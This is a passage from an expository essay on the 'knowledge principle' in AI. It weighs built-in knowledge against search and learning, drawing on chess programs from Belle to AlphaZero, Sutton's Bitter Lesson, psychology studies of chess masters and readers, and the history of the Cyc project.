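In 1971 Feigenbaum and colleagues quoted Newell's remark that the more general a method is, the less powerful it is. This follows from the same reasoning, because a general method has few grounds for ruling anything out. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Newell recalled how the field had learned this from theorem proving. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a way of doing logic that suited computers, and many researchers thought they now had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years it was clear that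 resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle other problems such as planning a robot's actions.

Newell also described a puzzle in which one observation removes the need for search. Two opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries every arrangement faces an enormous search. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the task is impossible. Newell's point was that nobody knew how to make a program find this way of looking at the board for itself. The puzzle is also a reason for caution about the word "large", since the knowledge that replaces the search here fits in a sentence.

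### The curve and its three thresholds

Lenat and Feigenbaum marked three points on their curve of performance against knowledge. The first is the well-formedness threshold, the minimum a program needs to know before anyone can state the task to it. The second is the competence threshold, where the program performs like a typical practitioner. The third is the total expert threshold, where it also handles almost all the rare cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum placed human experts between the second and third.

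They claimed that until a program becomes competent, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the one before. The eight-step problem shows how this could happen. A rule that cuts the choices at each step from ten to nine divides the work by 2.3. Cutting them from four to three divides it by 10, and from two to one by 256.

Once a program is competent, more knowledge can save it little search. Most of the remaining knowledge concerns rare cases, so the program seldom uses any one piece of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that adding knowledge and searching more were about equally worthwhile at this stage, because otherwise ordinary practitioners would already have learned the extra knowledge. This argument assumes that practitioners learn whatever is worth learning and that a rule's usefulness depends on how often it applies. The second assumption is a poor one in fields such as infectious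 disease, where missing a rare organism can kill the patient.

The way searches grow also explains why Lenat and Feigenbaum exempted fixed targets such as beating every human at chess. A search grows exponentially as a problem gets harder, but a fixed target needs only a fixed number of steps, however large, and computers will eventually be fast enough to complete them. They put understanding spoken words in real time and tracking the space shuttle in the same class.

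That exemption may be wider than they realised, because performing as well as a human expert is a fixed target in every field. Brute force doesn't work in medicine because nobody can write out the tree to be searched. A program can list the legal replies to a chess move, but not everything a drug might do in a patient's body. Search can therefore win most easily in games, and its victories there are most informative about other fields with equally exact rules.

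### What chess programs gained by looking further ahead

Epstein's *Game Playing* gives a branching factor of about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. Nearly all chess programs have followed a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program looks ahead a certain number of plies (single moves by one side), scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function that estimates who is winning, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Most of the program's chess knowledge is in the evaluation function.

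General methods can reduce the exponent too, which the 1987 argument left out. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the main one, alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. At best this lets it search about twice as deep for the same effort. Searching four more plies in full would multiply the number of positions by 35⁴, or 1.5 million, but Hsu puts the actual growth at about a thousandfold, which is close to the square root. Alpha-beta works for any game of this kind, but it saves this much only if the program looks at the best moves first. If it looks at the worst moves first, it saves nothing. Guessing which moves are likely to be good takes some knowledge of chess.

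A second device, quiescence search, shows how much a small piece of knowledge can help a program. A program that stops searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces may count the queen it has just captured but not the queen it is about to lose. Quiescence search follows captures until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplied the number of positions examined by two to four, while the four extra plies would have multiplied it by up to a thousand.

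Many experts underestimated what search could do. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner argued that the successful programs of the day could not be extended to master level. One of his reasons was the horizon effect, the errors a program makes because it does not examine positions beyond the depth at which its search stops. Less than ten years later Belle, a computer that Bell Laboratories built specially for fast chess search, became the first computer to reach the rank of national master in the United States.

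Belle's co-creator Ken Thompson then measured how much deeper search improved play by matching versions of Belle against each other, one searching a ply deeper than the other. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points, and the gain did not shrink between depths of three and eight plies. A player with a 200-point Elo lead scores about 75% against the weaker player. Heinz (2000) reviews this and later experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*.

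Although each extra ply brings a steady gain, it takes five to six times as much computing as the one before, by Hsu's figures. This is the growth that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind, but they treated hardware speed as constant, and over decades hardware became much faster. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a program gains a ply about every five years for the same money.

An experiment by Berliner's team in 1990 came closest to varying knowledge and search separately. The team played their chess machine Hitech and a version with less chess knowledge, Lotech, at depths of four to nine plies. Hitech gained 195 points from each extra ply and Lotech gained 232, which suggests that looking further ahead partly made up for knowing less. But each pairing played only 16 games. Heinz estimated that such matches need at least 1,000 games each and judged the results not statistically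 significant.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, placed real programs between two extremes. A program with perfect knowledge would not need to search, and one that could search to the end of the game would not need heuristics. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply of search brought a smaller gain. Chess looked like an exception. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, reported that in several experiments a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80 percent as search depth increased. They attributed this to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs that hid the decline.

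Heinz did not think they had proved this, so he ran a much bigger test with the commercial program Fritz 6. Over 14,650 games, the version looking six plies ahead scored 71 percent against the five-ply version, but the 12-ply version scored only 62 percent against the 11-ply one. As depth increased, the deeper program still lost about 11 percent of its games, but more of its wins became draws. Guid and Bratko later analysed more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three other programs, and found that how quickly the benefit of deeper search declined depended on the quality of a program's evaluation function. Search kept helping at every depth anyone tested, but its returns fell, which made improving a program's knowledge relatively more worthwhile.

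### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It used 480 special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second and admires how long human champions held out. By that measure Deep Blue searched 100 million times as fast as Kasparov, but his knowledge made up for enough of the difference that he lost by only one point.

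The match has become the standard example of brute force defeating knowledge, but Hsu, who designed the chips, gives a different account. He first wanted to see what would happen if he made a Belle-like machine a thousand times faster, but defeats changed the team's priorities. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of comparable strength who knew its weaknesses. In 1996 an earlier Deep Blue was tied with Kasparov after four games, but he then found its weak points and won the last two. Hsu blamed "serious gaps" in the programs' chess knowledge, though he thought Deep Blue's were smaller.

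For the rematch, the Deep Blue team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on each chip and to treat speed as secondary. They could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they spent the effort on chess knowledge instead. Some of the knowledge they added was in no chess book, because it was meant to correct mistakes that only a computer would make. They also changed the weights of positional features between games. Wikipedia's article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* classes the machine as an expert system.

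One match cannot show how much the added knowledge contributed. Deep Blue also does not count against the knowledge principle, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had exempted this target ten years earlier.

Checkers followed a similar course. In 1992 the program Chinook, which combined deep search with databases of solved endgames, lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley by four wins to two. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that the brute-force techniques of the time would not beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. In 2007, however, Schaeffer's group proved by computation that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

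### AlphaZero: knowledge that nobody supplied

Deep Blue's makers chose the features that its evaluation function measured. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and learned its own evaluation. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each legal move was and who was likely to win. At first these estimates were useless. Before each move the program searched ahead, guided by the network, and usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the eventual winner, which improved the next search. For chess, DeepMind repeated this over about 44 million games that the program played against itself.

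The trained program, AlphaZero, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero looked at about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish at about 60 million. AlphaZero therefore won with about a thousandth of the look-ahead, though it used more than a thousandth of the computing because each of its evaluations took far more arithmetic.

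This supports the knowledge principle, because the 1987 definition does not require the knowledge to come from people. Lenat and Feigenbaum even mentioned the common idea that knowledge is "compiled search", meaning the stored results of searches that nobody has to repeat, and AlphaZero's training is a literal example of this.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go by almost the same procedure, allows a rough estimate of what knowledge and search each contributed. DeepMind rated it with and without search. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, almost as high as that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the rating was 5,185. Learned knowledge was therefore enough for professional-level play, but search added more than 2,000 points, so its contribution is hard to call secondary.

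AlphaZero does refute several related claims, at least for games. Nobody can read its knowledge as separate rules, so expert play does not require the explicit knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted. They also held that a program that starts with little knowledge will learn slowly, but AlphaZero passed the best chess programs within hours. In 1987 they had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes mocking researchers who hoped for simple solutions.

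It is also a difficult case for Newell's remark about generality. One learning procedure mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat specialist programs at all three. But each trained network plays only one game. The inverse relationship between generality and power still holds for the networks, though not for the procedure that produced them.

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator in place of human knowledge. The rules of chess determine exactly what follows each move and who has won, so the program could generate as much accurate training data as its computing time allowed. The DENDRAL group had no such simulator, because even their best theory of how molecules break apart was incomplete, and someone had to get the missing facts from a laboratory.

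### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from such cases that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers, he says, build in their own knowledge of a field because it helps at once and is satisfying. Later, progress stalls, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. He thinks they keep making this mistake because they plan as if the available computing power were fixed, although its cost keeps falling exponentially.

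His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already put two of these four examples on their list of fixed targets, so they had allowed for part of his evidence. He also describes the 1997 chess result as simple search beating chess knowledge, but leaves out how much chess knowledge Hsu's team put into the machine.

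Sutton disagrees with Feigenbaum more about research strategy than about what a finished system contains. He wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum had similarly insisted that there were no "Maxwell's Equations of Thought" and that almost all the power was in the bulk of the knowledge. They concluded that people should start writing the knowledge down, while Sutton concluded that people should build only the methods that discover it. Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed only that writing it by hand was the fastest way in the 1980s, and Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

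Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that successful vision networks depend on convolution, which people designed to let a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. He thought that any comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. Sutton's essay does mention convolution as one of the few notions that modern networks still use, so the two men differ mainly about how much it matters. Supporters of Sutton can point to later evidence listed in Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson*. A study of 20 years of papers from a major computer-vision conference found strong adherence to Sutton's principles, and in reinforcement learning experiments, general techniques for stabilising training did much better than specialised improvements.

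In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computation and general methods keep winning, but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for this to continue. Sutton's essay does not answer this question, because all four of its fields have either exact rules or many recorded examples with a clear right answer.

Language models have since divided people who agree about the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton took the view that they are a dead end. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised the case: language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new design. Eight days later, in the podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel treated the reliance on human data as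 a fair criticism but argued that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning and is continuous with it.

Go offers a precedent for Sutton's side. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But a program can learn Go without human examples because each game ends with a winner, and many of the questions that people ask a language model have no such clear outcome to learn from.

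## Evidence from human experts and readers

Feigenbaum and his colleagues also argued from what people can and cannot do. They called people shallow outside their specialities and wrote, in a passage Feigenbaum later quoted, that very little expertise transfers from one speciality to another. They offered this as an observation without testing it. Psychologists did test it, and one of the first was Simon, from the opposing school.

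### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose a move. He found that masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer, but they considered good ones. The striking difference was in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds, a master could rebuild it almost perfectly.

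Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master (Hans Berliner, the critic of early chess programs), a strong club player and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces on random squares. The table shows roughly how many of the 25 or so pieces each player replaced correctly. The random-board figures are estimates from the published graph, taken from Gobet and Simon's *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996).

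| Player | Real middle-game positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Strong club player | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where a beginner sees separate pieces. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but a familiar group counts as one item. To find the groups, Chase and Simon timed the players as they rebuilt each board. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession tended to defend each other or stand side by side. After a pause of more than two seconds, the next piece usually had little relation to the last. Over three-quarters of the master's groups belonged to three stock types, such as chains of pawns and the usual defences around a castled king. The theory predicted that everyone would recall about the same number of groups, but the master recalled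 nearly eight and the beginner about five.

Estimates of how many patterns a chess master stores vary widely. Simon's ranged from 10,000 to 100,000, and about 50,000 became the usual figure. Dennis Holding, a critic of the theory, thought about 2,500 would be enough if a master recognises a pattern wherever it stands on the board. But players recall less when experimenters show them a mirror image of a position, which suggests that they store each pattern together with its location and so need many more patterns.

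If 50,000 is roughly right, it is 50 times the 1,000 rules at the top of Lenat and Feigenbaum's range for a competent expert program. The units differ, since a chain of four pawns is much less to know than PUFF's emphysema rule. Even so, this is better evidence than the expert systems that a single speciality can require a lot of knowledge.

Chess experts keep a small advantage in recalling random boards, although textbooks later reported that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

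Gobet and Simon did not attribute this to better memory in general. When Soviet psychologists gave top chess masters a battery of tests in 1927, the masters did better only on those that involved chess. Gobet and Simon thought instead that someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by luck. In a computer simulation, the more patterns the program had learned from real games, the more pieces it recalled from random boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same kind of advantage in other fields. As the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out, this counts against theories in which experts remember by grasping the overall meaning of a position, because a random position has no such meaning.

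These experiments measure recall rather than how well people choose moves. Chase and Simon also claimed that the patterns bring good moves to mind, which would explain why de Groot's masters spent so little time on bad ones. That is plausible, but the recall data don't establish it.

### Poor readers who knew baseball

Masters differ from beginners in many ways besides knowledge, including years of practice. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tried to separate knowledge from general skill. They tested the baseball knowledge of 624 American seventh and eighth graders, aged about 12 to 14, and chose 64 for the experiment. Half were good readers and half were poor readers, as measured by a standard comprehension test. In each half, 16 pupils knew a lot about baseball and 16 knew little.

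Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, re-enacted the play with wooden figures on a model field, and retold the story. Recht and Leslie divided the text into 197 separate ideas and counted how many each pupil recalled:

| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew baseball recalled two-thirds more of a passage about the game than good readers who did not. They concluded that knowledge of a subject can make up for generally low reading ability.

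Recht and Leslie's study became famous in education, and its critics think it has been given too much weight. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, argued that it gives no information about the relative importance of knowledge and reading skill. Recht and Leslie had excluded poor readers with weak vocabularies, so the two reading groups differed less than "good" and "poor" would imply. With 16 pupils in each cell, the study could easily miss a modest effect of reading skill. When Recht and Leslie tested all eight of their measures together, the difference between good and poor readers was not statistically significant, and they took this as evidence of no difference.

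The critics are right about that mistake, but they go too far in saying that good and poor readers did not differ. The published averages and variances allow a separate test of the retelling scores. Good readers recalled about 19 more ideas than poor readers, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one study in a hundred if reading skill made no difference. One test picked out of eight is not strong evidence, but the good readers also did better on nearly all the other measures. Knowing baseball added about 64 ideas. So reading skill probably did help, though less than a third as much as knowledge, on a passage full of baseball terms and with an examiner on hand to explain unfamiliar words.

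Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment closely on a larger scale. Bokhove (2024), in *Primary reading research*, cites a review that found 19 baseball studies between 1978 and 2018. Only one used the same measures, with 45 boys in a programme to prevent school dropout. The journalist Natalie Wexler, in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*, replies that 13 of the 19 shared the same two measures of baseball knowledge. Studies can share a knowledge test without repeating the experiment, so Bokhove has the stronger case here. Wexler's broader defence is stronger. She argues that sport only makes visible an effect that occurs with every text, and that similar effects appear with less jargon-heavy subjects such as the circulatory system and the Vietnam War.

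Larger bodies of evidence support a more moderate conclusion. According to Bokhove, a research review by Smith, Snow and colleagues (2021), *The role of background knowledge in reading comprehension*, found that knowledge only partly makes up for weak reading. *Content knowledge and comprehension* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 68,301 people, found a correlation of 0.41 between knowledge and comprehension, so knowledge accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in comprehension between readers. In experiments, teaching pupils about a subject improved their reading comprehension by 0.44 standard deviations on average, but only by 0.21 on standardised tests.

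The same meta-analysis found that lessons which got pupils to think of what they already knew had more than three times the effect of lessons which taught them something new. An experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, which Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe, suggests why. Students listened to a passage about a procedure that begins "First you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup." They understood almost nothing, even though they knew every word. The passage is about washing clothes, and it makes sense once you know that. The students already knew how clothes are washed, but they couldn't tell from the passage that this was the knowledge they needed. In a companion experiment, a picture that explained a similarly baffling passage helped students who saw it beforehand but not those who saw it afterwards.

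### General ability still counts

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of intelligence, a division Raymond Cattell proposed in the 1940s. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has learned and can use, and is measured by tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar material. In a typical test of it, a person sees a grid of abstract shapes with one missing and chooses which of several candidates completes the pattern. This requires no words or facts from school, although practice and familiarity with such puzzles help. Fluid intelligence usually declines from early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence holds up into old age.

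In these terms, the knowledge principle predicts that crystallised ability in the right field should explain most of expert performance. But people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, even very different ones. This qualifies Feigenbaum's remark about specialists. Skill at chess does not transfer to algebra, but a chess master may still learn algebra faster than most people.

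In 2002, David Hambrick and Randall Engle tested what they called the "knowledge-is-power hypothesis". In one version, people who know enough about a subject no longer depend on general abilities such as working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Adults who varied widely in age, working memory and knowledge of baseball listened to simulated radio commentaries on games and answered questions about them. Knowledge of baseball had a strong effect on how well they did. Working memory also helped, as much for the knowledgeable listeners as for the others. Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick later found a similar pattern among pianists playing unfamiliar music at sight. Hours of practice accounted for nearly half of the differences in performance, and working memory for about another 7 percent.

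Research on chess has moved the same way. In 1996 Gobet and Simon wrote that the few available studies showed no general cognitive advantage for chess players. *Checking the academic selection argument*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Sala, Burgoyne, Gobet, Hambrick and others, found that chess players do outperform non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. An earlier meta-analysis by Burgoyne, Hambrick and others found a correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill of 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. General ability may matter most while people are learning, or the correlation may be weaker among ranked players because they are a more similar group to begin with.

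These studies do not refute the knowledge principle, which says "primarily", and in each of them knowledge or practice contributed more than working memory. They do refute the stronger claim that only knowledge matters, at least for people. Reading research supports the same conclusion. Texas A&M (2026) summarises a study that combined about 50,000 correlations from 137 sets of cognitive and achievement tests. General intelligence mattered for reading, but less than some earlier meta-analyses had found, and comprehension-knowledge, a modern name for crystallised ability, had a strong role of its own.

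### Why people cannot simply look things up

E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar who founded a movement for fact-rich schooling, argued in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?* (2000) that people cannot leave most of their knowledge in books, because they need knowledge to use a reference work. He called it a paradox that pupils who learn fewer facts become worse at looking facts up. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to asking an AI system. They argued that novices do not know what they are missing, so they cannot frame a good question or tell whether an answer is plausible.

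The most direct experimental support is a 1987 study of dictionaries by George Miller and Patricia Gildea. Children looked up unfamiliar words and then used them in sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." The child had presumably read that to stimulate is to stir up. The experiment shows that a definition can mislead a reader who has never met the word in use. Oakley and colleagues add that the children would have learned more if taught the words in context, which is likely but goes beyond what the experiment shows.

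Hirsch also relied on the chess experiments. An expert takes in a new position quickly because most of it is familiar, and Hirsch thought a well-informed person reads an encyclopedia entry in the same way. His example is an entry on "planet" that mentions asteroids, comets and the solar system. Someone who does not know what a planet is will probably not know those words either. Nobody in the chess experiments looked anything up, so the step from chess to encyclopedias is an analogy. Hirsch also argued by analogy when he said a reader needs to know about 95 percent of the words for a lookup to be worthwhile, because he took a figure that vocabulary researchers had estimated for understanding a text and applied it to reference works.

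Other evidence for the principle is correlational. Hirsch reports that academic achievement has a correlation of 0.81 with general knowledge and only 0.42 with family background. But school tests partly measure general knowledge, so the two scores would correlate strongly even if knowing more did nothing to help a pupil learn. Oakley and colleagues note that IQ scores in several rich countries began to fall among people born after the mid-1970s, whose schools put less emphasis on memorising, but concede that this doesn't prove the change in schooling caused the decline. They also give a persuasive but hypothetical example of a nurse who never learned her multiplication tables and so fails to notice when a calculator gives ten times the right dose.

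A 2025 study, described in The Hechinger Report, tested Hirsch's remedy using the Core Knowledge lessons that his foundation promotes. The 565 kindergarten children who received the lessons did better on the topics and words taught in them than 626 children who did not. They did no better on general tests of language, vocabulary or listening, though the pandemic cut the study short and it did not test reading. These results fit Feigenbaum's emphasis on specific knowledge better than they fit Hirsch's hope that enough facts will improve general understanding.

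### From people to machines

Comparisons between people provide limited evidence about AI, because people all have roughly the same kind of brain. Two chess players may differ a thousandfold in how many patterns they have stored, but not in how many positions they can examine per second, so knowledge is bound to explain a large share of the difference in their skill. Studies of human players could not have shown how much Deep Blue would gain from its speed.

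Knowledge is also especially useful to people because their short-term memory is so small. Grouping 25 chess pieces into a few patterns greatly helps someone who can hold only about seven items in mind, but a computer doesn't need the patterns because it can store the whole board exactly. Hirsch's argument depends on the same limit, since he says novices struggle because people can take in only three or four new items before they start to fade. A machine that can keep a whole reference book available while it works would not have that problem, though it could still misunderstand a definition.

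Human studies cannot test the breadth hypothesis either, because every participant already has common sense. Even the pupils who knew least about baseball knew that a ball falls when nobody catches it and that a runner cannot be in two places at once. An experiment can compare people who know a little about baseball with people who know a lot, but it cannot remove the rest of what they know.

Human experts show that a mind with modest powers of search can reach a very high level by relying on a large store of specific knowledge, so the approach Feigenbaum recommended can work. The laundry passage points to a difficulty that affects computers as well as people. The more knowledge a system has, the more it needs a way to pick out the small part that applies to the case at hand.

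## Cyc: the attempt to build the large knowledge base

A direct test of the breadth hypothesis needs a system that starts with no common sense, so that its builders can add some and see what changes. Lenat began building one in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and named it Cyc, from "encyclopedia". He knew it was a gamble, but in *Doug Lenat*, a profile written while he was still a young researcher, he said a 2 to 10 percent chance of changing how the world works was worth taking.

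### The argument for breadth

According to the breadth hypothesis, when people's expertise runs out, they fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with unrelated fields. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the project's first published plan, explained how a system might use such analogies. Suppose the system has matched bacteria with enemy soldiers, infection with invasion and drugs with weapons. It has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart. It could propose one and fill in most of the terms by substitution. A person would then judge whether the new rule was any good.

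Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that such guesses should often succeed because the world has a moderate number of kinds of cause. Two situations that are alike in several unexplained ways therefore often have a cause in common, and if they do, they are probably alike in other ways too. If there were a vast number of kinds of cause, most similarities would be coincidences.

Their best evidence came from ordinary language. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" have the same grammar, but the pen is an enclosure in the first and a writing tool in the second. To know who was flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader needs some idea of how big the statue is and how people travel. From "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened", a reader infers that Wellington heard the news and outlived Napoleon. Programmers could supply the facts that any one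 text needed, but another text would need different ones.

These examples show that readers use a wide stock of knowledge, but they give no reason to think that a machine must hold it as written statements. Language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now routinely settle such questions, contrary to Lenat's (1995) claim that statistics about which words occur together could not.

A broad knowledge base was also supposed to let expert systems be combined. The builders of each system represent time, place and people's beliefs in whatever simplified way suits their task, so the rules of two systems seldom fit together even when their fields are close. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that combining many systems would require something close to the full common sense that people share.

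### Why not let the program learn?

Lenat's doubts about learning came from two of his own programs. AM, his doctoral project, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics for forming and judging new ones. It arrived at the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Lenat could improve its results by adding heuristics, but never for long. His next program, Eurisko, could invent heuristics. It designed strange fleets that won a war-game tournament two years in a row. Lenat discarded its bad ideas each morning, and he credited himself with 60 percent of the first win. Eurisko also eventually stopped making progress.

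Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that AM and Eurisko stalled because they knew too little at the start, and compared this to a campfire too far from the trees to start a blaze. They said a system that knows little learns slowly because it has trouble telling whether a new generalisation is worth keeping. This explanation is plausible, but nobody ran either program with much more starting knowledge to see whether it lasted longer. AlphaZero later learned very fast from almost no starting knowledge, though it had exact rules to learn from.

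The plan followed from this belief. Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched curves of how fast a system could gain knowledge by three methods, depending on how much it already knew. Entering knowledge by hand goes at a steady pace whatever the system knows. Learning from reading and conversation barely works at first but later becomes much faster than entry by hand. Discovery is slower than reading but is the only method left once a system knows everything that people know. The builders would therefore start by hand, switch to reading when it became faster, and end with a system that ran its own experiments. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first two stages to take about a decade each. The curves, like their curve of performance, contained no data.

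The 1987 budget for the first stage rested on the estimates of about a million concepts described earlier. The project's first plan had pointed to far fewer. In 1985 the team meant to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, at about a day's work per paragraph. It expected that after the first few thousand, every ten new articles would need only about one new frame, because the knowledge base would already contain almost everything in them. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), a history pieced together from archived web pages, talks and press reports, takes this to imply about 50,000 concepts in all. In 1987 the estimate from the same 30,000 articles was 900,000 concepts.

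### Writing down what nobody writes down

Lenat's team went through the encyclopedia sentence by sentence to record what the writer had assumed the reader already knew, not to copy out the text. If an article mentions that smelters use up coke in turning ore into metal, the reader can tell that coke and ore must be worth less than the metal. The team would enter that, and then the more general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them. They also looked for events that a reader would infer had happened between one sentence and the next.

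This was hard because ordinary sentences are vaguer than they look. Lenat and colleagues counted six readings of the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might, for example, be small in absolute size, smaller than expected for a water bird, or small relative to the grebe's body. The intended reading was that a grebe's wings are small for its body, compared with the same proportion in other water birds. The team gave each reading its own kind of entry, because a program that confused the readings would draw false conclusions.

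Other difficulties appeared only when Cyc reasoned from its knowledge. The team had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and Cyc concluded that a melted bronze statue is still a statue. From its records of people, it concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat. Each fact has limits that no one would think to mention to another person, and the team often found them by watching Cyc make mistakes.

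A program can record "John gave Mary a book" as a relation between two people and a book, but that relation has no place for details such as "last August" or "in the library". Cyc's engineers therefore treated the giving itself as an object. Separate statements record who gave, who received and what was given, and anyone can add more statements about the event without changing the existing ones.

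The engineers also gave up on a single consistent set of truths. They divided the knowledge base into contexts, called microtheories, so that a statement such as "Socrates is alive" can be true in a context set in 450 BC and false in one set today. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact.

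Reasoning over Cyc's millions of statements was slow. A general-purpose logic engine can in principle work out that a dog is not a cat by chaining through definitions, but with so many statements there are far too many chains to try. So the team wrote modules that each handled one pattern quickly. One dealt only with categories that exclude each other. It could conclude that anything in the first category, or in a subcategory of the first, is outside the second. Cyc had two such modules in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. They posted partial results to a shared workspace where other modules could use them. In 2007 the engineers found that the system ran faster with its most general reasoner switched off, and by 2010 they had stopped using that reasoner.

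Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a standard evaluator to be enough to apply the system's strategies, but Cyc needed more than a thousand special-purpose programs. This illustrates Feigenbaum's doubts about general methods very well, but it fits less well with the claim that knowledge is all there is. The 1987 definition allows those programs to count as knowledge, but writing them was a large engineering effort that the budget of a million frames did not include.

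### Forty years of growth

In a 1994 WIRED interview, *CYC-O*, Lenat said that his estimate of the rules Cyc needed had risen from one million to two million and then to four million, and that 20 to 40 million things remained to add. Around 1990, the team replaced Cyc's frames with a richer logical language and then re-entered much of its work by hand. The next table compares Cyc's size, in assertions (single facts or rules), with Lenat's predictions at the time.

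| Year | Assertions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | no comparable figure | Ready to learn by reading in 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007; all that humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95 percent of the way to learning for itself |

In 1995 Lenat estimated that building Cyc's roughly 100,000 concepts and million assertions had taken about 100 person-years. By 2022 Cyc held some 30 million assertions but had still not begun to learn on its own. It had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987.

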